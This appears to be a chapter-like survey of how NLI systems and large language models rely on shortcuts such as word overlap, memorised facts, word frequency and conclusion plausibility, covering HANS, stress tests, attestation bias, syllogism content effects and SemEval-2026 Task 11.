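Systems based on word overlap already did well in the RTE challenges. Adams, Nicolae and colleagues (2007), in *Textual Entailment Through Extended Lexical Overlap and Lexico-Semantic Matching*, built a program that matched each hypothesis word to the most similar word in the text, using WordNet and counts from a search engine. It multiplied the similarity scores and reversed the result if it found an odd number of unmatched negations such as "not". It scored 67% on the third challenge's test set, compared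 with a majority-class baseline of 51.25%. They also built a program that analysed grammar and coreference, but it did worse in development, partly because the tools it relied on made mistakes.

The score was 80% on pairs from question answering but only 53.5% on pairs from information extraction, where the hypothesis often states a relation between two people or things that the text mentions. As in the Simonyi example, the text can contain all the names in the hypothesis without the relation holding.

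In MultiNLI, complete word overlap is a very reliable cue for entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that, among training pairs in which all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, 2,158 are labeled entailment and only 261 have another label. A model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn a special rule for negation and still ignore word order.

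Builders of newer datasets can check directly whether word overlap predicts the label. *SEA-NLI* predicts labels from overlap alone, assigning "entailment" to the highest overlap, "contradiction" to the middle range and "neutral" to the lowest. This method scored an F1 of 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on the hard set left after filtering. Overlap is much less predictive on the hard set, though it still helps a little.

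### True conclusions that share few words

Most work on overlap has looked at false hypotheses that a model accepts because the words match. Rajaee and colleagues also looked at true hypotheses that a model rejects because the words don't match. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, tested them on all of SNLI, and merged neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment":

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
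|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to under 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to under 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to under 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| 0 | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The models accept most false hypotheses only when every word also appears in the premise, and one new word is often enough to prevent the error. They reject true hypotheses over a much wider range of overlap, and BERT rejects nearly half of the true hypotheses with the lowest non-zero overlap.

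Rajaee and colleagues call this a "reverse bias", but bias may not be the only cause. Pairs with low overlap are often harder. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", though the sentences share no words, and a model has to know that couples are people and that grass is usually outdoors to recognize the entailment. A model without this knowledge would fail even if it didn't rely on overlap. Rajaee and colleagues also acknowledge that some SNLI labels are noisy, especially among the rarer kinds of pair. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributes, but all of them matter for knowledge-dependent inference, because unstated knowledge often connects two sentences with different words.

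Large language models may also rely on word overlap. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to do worse on inferences involving metaphor when the two sentences shared fewer words. The datasets with less overlap also tended to have longer sentences, so overlap may not be the reason.

### HANS

A challenge set is a test set built so that a particular surface cue gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the best-known one for overlap, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three rules of thumb, or heuristics, that a model might learn from MultiNLI:

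| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

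The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is itself a special case of lexical overlap.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". A program filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, making 30,000 items. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a non-entailment item was neutral or a contradiction.

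The HANS dataset uses a vocabulary in which any noun could plausibly go with any verb. It leaves out pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", since a model could reject the second sentence just because books don't read. Where an item depends on how a particular verb behaves, the dataset uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction.

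They then trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN uses the grammatical structure of the sentence. The fourth model was BERT.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed items: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailed items: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
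| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

BERT's average over the six groups is about 55%, close to chance, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. It was wrong on every item that swaps the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

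People also make mistakes on HANS. Crowd workers scored 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded those who failed simple checks, and three people trained in linguistics scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they were not just labeling every pair with matching words as entailed.

The figure of 16% for BERT comes from one training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final classifier. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps it ranged from 0% to 66%, so MultiNLI accuracy did not show whether a version got most of these items right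 or none. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap items for an ordinarily trained BERT, which is within the 5% to 55% range.

Researchers still use HANS, including on larger models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) tests LLaMA and Qwen models on it. The paper's training method helped mainly on the non-entailed items.

### The stress tests

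In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first took 100 errors that a strong MultiNLI model made on the matched development set and sorted them by apparent cause. Word overlap was the largest identifiable category, at 29%, and included false hypotheses that shared many words with the premise and true ones that shared few. Negation accounted for 13% and world knowledge for 12%. They found no obvious cause for 26%.

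They then wrote programs to generate six tests. The table gives the average matched accuracy of four leading models of the time on these tests. The same models averaged 72.4% on MultiNLI's own matched development set.

| Test | How the program made the pairs | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Replace one word of a sentence with its opposite | 19.4% | 53.0 |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number from an algebra problem, or add "more than" or "less than" | 27.6% | 44.8 |
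| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 47.1% | 25.3 |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 52.3% | 20.1 |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | 54.8% | 17.6 |
| Spelling errors | Misspell one word of the hypothesis | 61.1% | 11.3 |

The word overlap test has a slightly misleading name, because it lowers the overlap between premise and hypothesis. One MultiNLI premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and its hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent". Three of the hypothesis's six words appear in the premise. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis adds four words that don't appear in the premise, so the overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while the meaning stays the same. With this phrase added, wrong "neutral" answers rose from about a third of all errors to between 74%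 and 86% for three of the four models.

Word overlap evidently affected the negation test too. Naik and colleagues expected the added "not" to make the models wrongly answer "contradiction" more often, but they wrongly answered "neutral" more often instead. The extra unmatched words evidently affected the answers more than the negation did.

The antonymy test has the opposite problem. "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" differ by one word, as the pairs in Breaking NLI do. When the models got the antonymy pairs wrong, they usually answered "entailment". Nearly identical sentences also explain many of the errors on numerical reasoning, where all four models scored below the 33% expected by chance.

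People who labelled a sample of the word overlap pairs matched the official label 91% of the time, so the strangeness of the added phrases alone does not explain a loss of 20 points.

### Whether the model or the training data is at fault

A model might fail a challenge set because it cannot learn the distinction being tested, or because its training data lack the examples needed to learn it. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) argues that a test is fair only if the training data are enough to support the generalisation it requires. By that standard, HANS may be unfair to a model trained on MultiNLI, because MultiNLI has so few examples where the hypothesis repeats the premise's words but does not follow from it.

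McCoy and colleagues tested this by retraining their models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new items, about 8% as many as in the original training set. The new items were made from the HANS templates, but none was in HANS. BERT then scored 100% on all six groups, and its MultiNLI accuracy did not fall. ESIM did almost as well. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right, as we would expect from a model that ignores word order.

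So BERT could learn to answer these items, but it might have learned the templates rather than the grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some templates out of the added data and testing BERT on those. It scored 100% on subject-object swaps that it had not trained on, so it had learned something more general. But it scored 0% on passives. When the only passives in the added data were labelled non-entailment, BERT no longer accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", an inference it had got right before the retraining. It had apparently replaced the old surface cue with a new one, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

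Min and colleagues got a similar result with far less data. They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped the subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 1,215 such pairs raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items from 28% to 73%. Accuracy also rose from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses, which the added pairs did not target. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented much of the relevant grammar but had not learned from MultiNLI that the task required it. Passives were again an exception. Accuracy on them was 13%, and BERT may have lacked the grammatical knowledge to handle them.

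Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, applied the same idea to the stress tests. They gave trained models a small number of examples from each test and checked whether the gap between the test and MultiNLI closed:

- On word overlap and negation, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for ESIM, without hurting its MultiNLI accuracy. Liu and colleagues put the original failure down to gaps in the training data.
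- On spelling errors and length mismatch, the extra examples barely helped, which points to a weakness in the models.
- On numerical reasoning, the gap closed completely but MultiNLI accuracy fell substantially. A program with three simple rules can score over 80% on this test, so the models probably learned similar rules instead of arithmetic.

Even for negation, closing the gap between challenge and ordinary scores by retraining is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network on MultiNLI with "and false is not true" added to a copy of every example. It then scored 69% on the negation test, close to its 70% on ordinary MultiNLI. But it scored 49% when they changed the phrase to "and green is not red", because it had learned to ignore only the original phrase. Retraining on challenge items is therefore informative only if the final test differs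 from the added items in more than its vocabulary.

More data do not always help. Geiger and colleagues built artificial datasets that provably contained enough information to learn the required generalisation, but standard neural models still failed to learn it.

The objection is largely right about BERT and subject-object swaps, and Min and colleagues' result is the best evidence for it. But it does not establish that a high MultiNLI score shows understanding. The test set comes from the same source as the training data, so if training on MultiNLI does not lead a model to learn that word order matters, the test set hardly measures whether the model has learned it.

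### Passing HANS is no evidence of world knowledge

HANS tests grammar and the meanings of a few function words and verbs, such as "if", "probably" and "said". McCoy and colleagues deliberately removed differences in plausibility, so knowing about doctors or lawyers doesn't help decide which one visited the other. BERT reached 100% by training on more sentences of the same kind, which contain no facts about rivers, trials or heat.

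HANS also excludes most pairs that need such facts, including the one about the exothermic reaction (overlap 2/6), because every word of a HANS hypothesis occurs in its premise. Training a model to do better on HANS may therefore not help with such pairs. Rajaee and colleagues tried three methods for reducing reliance on overlap. One raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed items from 29% to 62%, but none made much difference on true hypotheses with low overlap.

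The stress tests have a similar gap. Naik and colleagues attributed 12% of the errors they examined to missing world knowledge, but they did not build a test for it because a large one is hard to generate without people. Errors of this kind can persist across many models. McCoy, Min and Linzen found 526 MultiNLI items that all 100 of their BERT models got wrong. In one, a character breaks something back "to about the length of his forearm", and the hypothesis is that he snapped it until it was a couple of inches long. Recognizing the contradiction requires knowing roughly how long a forearm is.

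## Recognising a familiar statement instead of drawing the inference

Word overlap and cue phrases are shortcuts in the wording of a dataset. A large language model can also use facts learned from its training text as a shortcut. Suppose the premise is "George Bush resided in Texas" and the hypothesis is "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The hypothesis does not follow, since most people who live in Texas are not politicians. But a model that already takes the hypothesis to be true may answer "entailment" anyway. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this tendency attestation bias. A statement is attested if the training text contains it in some form.

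Attestation bias is different from using background knowledge to connect two sentences. To infer that there are Algerians in France from a premise about Algerians in Paris, a model needs the fact that Paris is in France. That fact doesn't help if the premise puts the Algerians in Oslo, so a model that uses it properly will change its answer. A model with attestation bias answers "entailment" for both premises because its background knowledge already includes the hypothesis that there are Algerians in France. The condition on K alone rules out this case.

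### Asking a model what it already accepts

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training text, so McKenna and colleagues measured attestation by giving each model the hypothesis without its premise and asking whether it was true, false or unknown. Strictly, this measures which statements a model accepts as true rather than which ones appeared in its training text.

The experiments tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. All three are long out of date, so the study is now useful mainly for its methods and the kind of error it revealed. Each prompt included four solved examples with explanations, because without them LLaMA and PaLM did little better than guessing.

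Most of the tests used the directional part of the Levy/Holt dataset, which has 1,784 test pairs, half of them entailments. Both sentences in a pair mention the same two things but differ in the relation between them. Each entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the reverse does not hold, because a country could have just a few geysers.

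McKenna and colleagues deliberately left out datasets that involve world knowledge, such as the science questions in OpenBookQA. They wanted to test reasoning about the meanings of words, so they counted any influence from stored facts as a fault. Their results therefore don't show how well the models used facts when an inference needed them.

### Random premises

In the first test, McKenna and colleagues kept each hypothesis and replaced the relation in the premise with a random one that can hold between the same types of entities. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails that he is a politician from Texas, became "George Bush resided in Texas". "Entailment" is then nearly always the wrong answer, as in Elazar and colleagues' test with random premises.

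The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. GPT-3.5 gave this answer for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had called true and 18.8% of the others.

Some of these answers were right. McKenna and colleagues checked the new pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were true entailments by accident. Those pairs are probably too few to explain GPT-3.5's 22-point gap, because they would have to be heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses to produce it.

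Adding the instruction "Ignore the veracity of these statements" barely helped. GPT-3.5's two rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, which leaves the ratio at 2.2. LLaMA and PaLM also showed the bias without any later training to follow instructions, so that training is not its source.

### Replacing the names

The second test changed the names in both sentences and kept the relations. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is equally good for any other exporter and product. McKenna and colleagues tried three kinds of replacement:

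- Placeholders: "location X exports tons of food Y".
- Rare names: "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies".
- Common names: "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith".

They then measured recall, the share of true entailments that a model labels as entailments:

| Names in the pair | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
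| Rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% to 55.3%, but its precision, the share of its "entailment" answers that were right, rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Since half the pairs are entailments, these figures imply that GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for about 74% of the original pairs and only 40% of those with common names. Its overall accuracy fell from about 68% to 65%, so the drop in recall alone would exaggerate any loss in its ability to reason.

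With the original names, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "entailment" whether or not the hypothesis followed. It wrongly accepted about 56% of the non-entailments, compared with 25% when the names were changed. This supports McKenna and colleagues' conclusion that names help a model retrieve what it has memorised, but it does not show that new names destroyed an ability the model had before.

All three models had lower recall with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues infer that the more a model's training data covers something, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it. Another possibility is that the training data includes enough about Helsinki to make a model treat the claim that it exports apples as unlikely, but too little about Sloterdijk to have that effect on any claim about him. In either case, stored knowledge affects an answer that should depend only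 on the two sentences.

The effect was weaker on the first RTE dataset. GPT-3.5's recall fell from 96.5% to 80.5% with common names, PaLM's fell by only two points, and LLaMA's rose with rare names and placeholders.

### Pairs whose labels oppose the bias

A model that accepts familiar hypotheses regardless of the premise can still score well if most of those hypotheses follow from their premises. McKenna and colleagues therefore split each test set by whether the correct label agrees with this bias. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and models accept the second sentence even without the first, so the label agrees with the bias. If the sentences are swapped, the label opposes the bias. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", because Google could have created YouTube itself, but the hypothesis is still familiar.

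They scored each half with a normalised AUC, or area under the curve. A model's confidence in its answer gives an estimated probability of entailment for each pair, and a researcher can count every pair above a chosen threshold as an entailment. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well the model separates entailments from other pairs.

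If half the pairs are entailments, random guessing gives an area of about 50%. McKenna and colleagues rescale the area so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100:

normalised AUC = 100 × (AUC − 50) / (100 − 50).

An AUC of 74.6%, for example, becomes 49.2. The normalised scores were:

| Model | Levy/Holt, label agrees with bias | Levy/Holt, label opposes bias | RTE-1, agrees | RTE-1, opposes |
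|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, GPT-3.5 went from a very good classifier to one only slightly better than guessing. It still made some use of the premise, since a model that answered purely from memory would get every opposed pair wrong and score below 0.

Memory is also only part of the explanation. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in the same pairs with placeholders, GPT-3.5 could no longer recall facts about the names, and it labelled only two of the hypotheses true. It still scored 67.1 on the first group and 18.8 on the second, a gap of 48 points compared with 74 originally. The opposed pairs must therefore have been harder for some other reason too. For LLaMA and PaLM, placeholders removed more than two-thirds of the gap.

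In a smaller experiment by McKenna and colleagues, GPT-4 also did substantially worse on the opposed pairs. The size of the drop depends on the data as well as the model, since PaLM lost 48 points on Levy/Holt but fewer than four on RTE-1.

### Common words and general words

Some of the remaining gap may come from frequency bias, a tendency to answer "entailment" when the relation in the premise is rarer in ordinary text than the one in the hypothesis. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is far more common than "consists chiefly of". A model that only compared these frequencies would answer correctly for this pair and for its reverse.

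McKenna and colleagues tested for this bias separately from memory by combining random premises with placeholder names. The models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise's wording was rarer than the hypothesis's.

The cue works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one. For example, if someone whispers to you, they talk to you. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared pairs of specific and general verbs from WordNet and found that the general verbs were about three times as frequent on average.

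In the entailments of several datasets, hypothesis verbs are more frequent than premise verbs, but the size of the difference varies greatly. In Levy/Holt, they are more than twice as frequent. In RTE and MultiNLI, they are only 2% and 5% more frequent, so relative frequency alone can't be a very useful cue there.

Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on a set of inferences that are valid but contrary to fact, and tested them on Levy/Holt before and after. They divided the test pairs by whether the label agrees with the frequency bias. An entailment from "died" to "perished" would oppose it, because "perished" is the rarer word. The scores are AUC without the rescaling:

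| Model | Agrees, before | Opposes, before | Agrees, after | Opposes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points on the pairs that agree with the bias and hardly at all on the others, so their average scores alone could be mistaken for a general improvement in inference. Cheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning taught the models the frequency pattern and weakened their ability to reason in the other direction. The results for the smaller models fit the first claim well, but the second seems too strong, since the scores on the opposed pairs moved by less than three points and two of them went up. LLaMA-3-70B barely changed on either group.

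Comparing word frequencies, like counting words, gives the same answer for the exothermic reaction pair whether or not it mentions the well-cooled reactor, because "exothermic" is rarer than "hot".

### Believable and unbelievable syllogisms

Psychologists knew about a similar problem in people long before language models. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard reported that people often accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. A content effect is the influence of a conclusion's believability on judgements of whether it follows from the premises.

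*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on several kinds of problem. On simple NLI pairs, both were highly accurate and content made little difference. Both were less accurate on syllogisms, which are harder, and they did significantly better when the content supported the logic.

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each of which relates two categories using "all", "no", "some" or "some ... not". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give an example for each combination of validity and plausibility, where "plausible" means that the conclusion is true in the real world:

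| Group | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. | Some dogs are canines. |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. | Some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. | Some dogs are canines. |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. | No dogs are canines. |

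The valid examples assume that each category has at least one member. A model that judges only the conclusion will get the right answer in the first and last groups and the wrong answer in the other two.

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms of this kind and tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They report these accuracies for two of the models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step:

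| Group | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

When they answered directly, both models rejected about 39% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. Reasoning step by step removed most of the difference. Older results may therefore not apply to newer models, which often write out their reasoning by default.

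*LogicSkills*, by Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), found no sign of a content effect. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same logical problems in English and in nonsense words, such as "All raths are uffish". Average accuracy at picking the conclusions that follow was 81.1% in English and 82.8% in nonsense. The English sentences, though, are like "A human chased a donkey that chased it", which nobody has a prior opinion about. The comparison shows that the models did not need meaningful words, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a conclusion is plainly true or false.

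### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a regular series of competitions in language processing, included a task in 2026 on judging the validity of syllogisms regardless of their content. The training data were in English only, but the tests covered 12 languages. In two subtasks, systems only had to judge whether an argument was valid. The other two added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to identify the premises on which the conclusion depends.

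One training example has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The 960 English training items fall into the same four groups as above, with 234 to 246 items in each.

The organisers measured the content effect (CE) by comparing a system's accuracy on these groups. CE is the average of two kinds of difference, both in percentage points:

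- between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity;
- between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility.

They combined it with accuracy (Acc) in a single score:

score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, by Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), describes a system with an accuracy of 95.29 and a CE of 3.21 on the first subtask. Its score was therefore 95.29 / (1 + ln(4.21)), or about 39. With a CE of 0 it would have scored 95.29, so a difference of about three points between groups reduced its score by more than half.

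That penalty would be reasonable if a CE of 3 were good evidence of bias, but it usually isn't. The English test set has only 191 items, about 48 in each group, so one extra error in a group changes its accuracy by two points. Kartáč and colleagues calculated what would happen to an imaginary system that is equally accurate on all four groups and makes its errors at random. With N items in each group and accuracy a, written as a fraction, its expected CE is approximately

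200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

For a system that is right 98% of the time, this gives a CE of about 2.3 and a score of about 45. Kartáč and colleagues simulated many such systems and found that only four of the competition entries had a CE significantly higher than chance errors would produce. The score separates perfect systems from nearly perfect ones, but it is a poor guide to which of the nearly perfect ones are influenced by content.

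CE also rises when a system favours one label. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, used a language model to extract the logical structure of each argument and a logic solver to judge it. The solver never received the words, yet this combination had a CE of 26. It was right on 98% of invalid arguments and only 52% of valid ones. By their averages, accuracy differed by about 45 points between valid and invalid arguments but only about 2 between plausible and implausible ones, so the arguments' content accounted for hardly any of the CE.

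### Systems that remove the content

At least nine entries scored a perfect 100 on the first subtask. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrites the argument in a standard form and replaces the categories with letters, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A."
2. A program identifies the type of each sentence and the position of the category that the two premises share.
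3. The program looks up this combination in a table. There are 256 possible combinations, of which 24 are valid.

*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, by Fu, He and colleagues (2026), reports another score of 100 from a table of the same 24 forms. A table like this contains no facts about the world, so the final step cannot favour a conclusion because it is believable.

Muhamad and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash judge the arguments directly. It got 98.43% right with a CE of 2.13, for a score of 45.74. Random errors at that accuracy would produce a CE of about 2, although the paper attributes some of the errors to plausibility. The jump from 46 to 100 therefore comes mostly from the scoring formula. Smaller models gain more from the method. Kartáč and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters translate the sentences into logic for a theorem prover, which raised its accuracy on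 their validation data from 84% to 96%.

Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver reached only 74.7% accuracy overall, because the language model that translated the sentences for the solver often misread them. In one case it took "There are no humans that are not made of glass" to mean that no humans are made of glass. A misreading nearly always makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid, so the solver rejected many valid arguments. Their best system, which consulted the solver only when five language-model classifiers split three to two, reached 94.3%.

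Other languages cause further errors. French uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so the premise that all dogs are canines became "all chiens are chiens", and Muhamad and colleagues' program could no longer find three categories. They fixed this by having the model write the logical structure in English first, which raised their multilingual accuracy from 96.88% to 100%.

A system can do well without an explicit table. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on syllogisms that a program generated from rules. Their training method penalised differences between plausible and implausible items. Muhamad and colleagues' copy of the leaderboard lists the team at 100 on two of the four subtasks.

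Kartáč and colleagues attribute 10 of their system's 21 validation errors to incorrect official labels. In one example, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that no birds can fly. The argument is valid, but the dataset labelled it invalid. They found no errors of this type in the test set.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

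Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause of content effects inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged the activations for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result is a "validity vector", a direction in which activations shift when the model calls an argument valid. They made a plausibility vector in the same way from single statements that the model called true or false.

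The two vectors were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two main models. To check whether this was just because both tasks are yes-or-no questions, the paper also compared the validity vector with vectors for two other yes-or-no tasks, recognising harmless requests and recognising more general terms. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

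Researchers then added the plausibility vector to a model's activations while it judged validity, or subtracted it, depending on the model's original answer. In some of the later layers, this reversed a large share of its answers. The validity vector also changed judgements of truth, so the link is causal, at least under this kind of intervention. Content effects were also larger for models and prompts where the two vectors were more similar.

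However, the similarity can't be the whole cause, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity. The activations come from just before the final answer, so they may not reflect what happens during the reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models link the two concepts because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, but they did not test this.

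They also found a vector that reduces the effect. On their scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect, adding it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072. But the model's accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so it made almost as many mistakes as before, spread more evenly over believable and unbelievable conclusions.

### Premises that contradict known facts

The premises of a syllogism contain all the information needed to reach its conclusion. A harder kind of test gives a model a false premise and asks a question that also requires true background knowledge. For example, in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is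 in Paris.

They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) on yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt stated a causal link and then asked about a possible effect:

| Stated link | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| New | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
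| Contradicts known facts | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the models gained nothing from premises that contradicted facts they had learned. GPT-5's longer reasoning did not help, although step-by-step reasoning had nearly removed the content effect on syllogisms. This may be because a syllogism supplies every fact needed, whereas these questions require working out which learned facts still hold.

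The questions may be part of the problem. Someone who reads that excessive rain expands deserts could reasonably wonder whether to imagine a world with different physics or point out the mistake. A cactus might also rot in that much rain. The Eiffel Tower question is clearer, because the word "if" marks the premise as a supposition.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, marked the explanations. Half of the score is the share of an answer's causal links that its text properly supports. The other half comes from a marking scheme written for each question, which includes whether the answer keeps to the premise.

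| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 |

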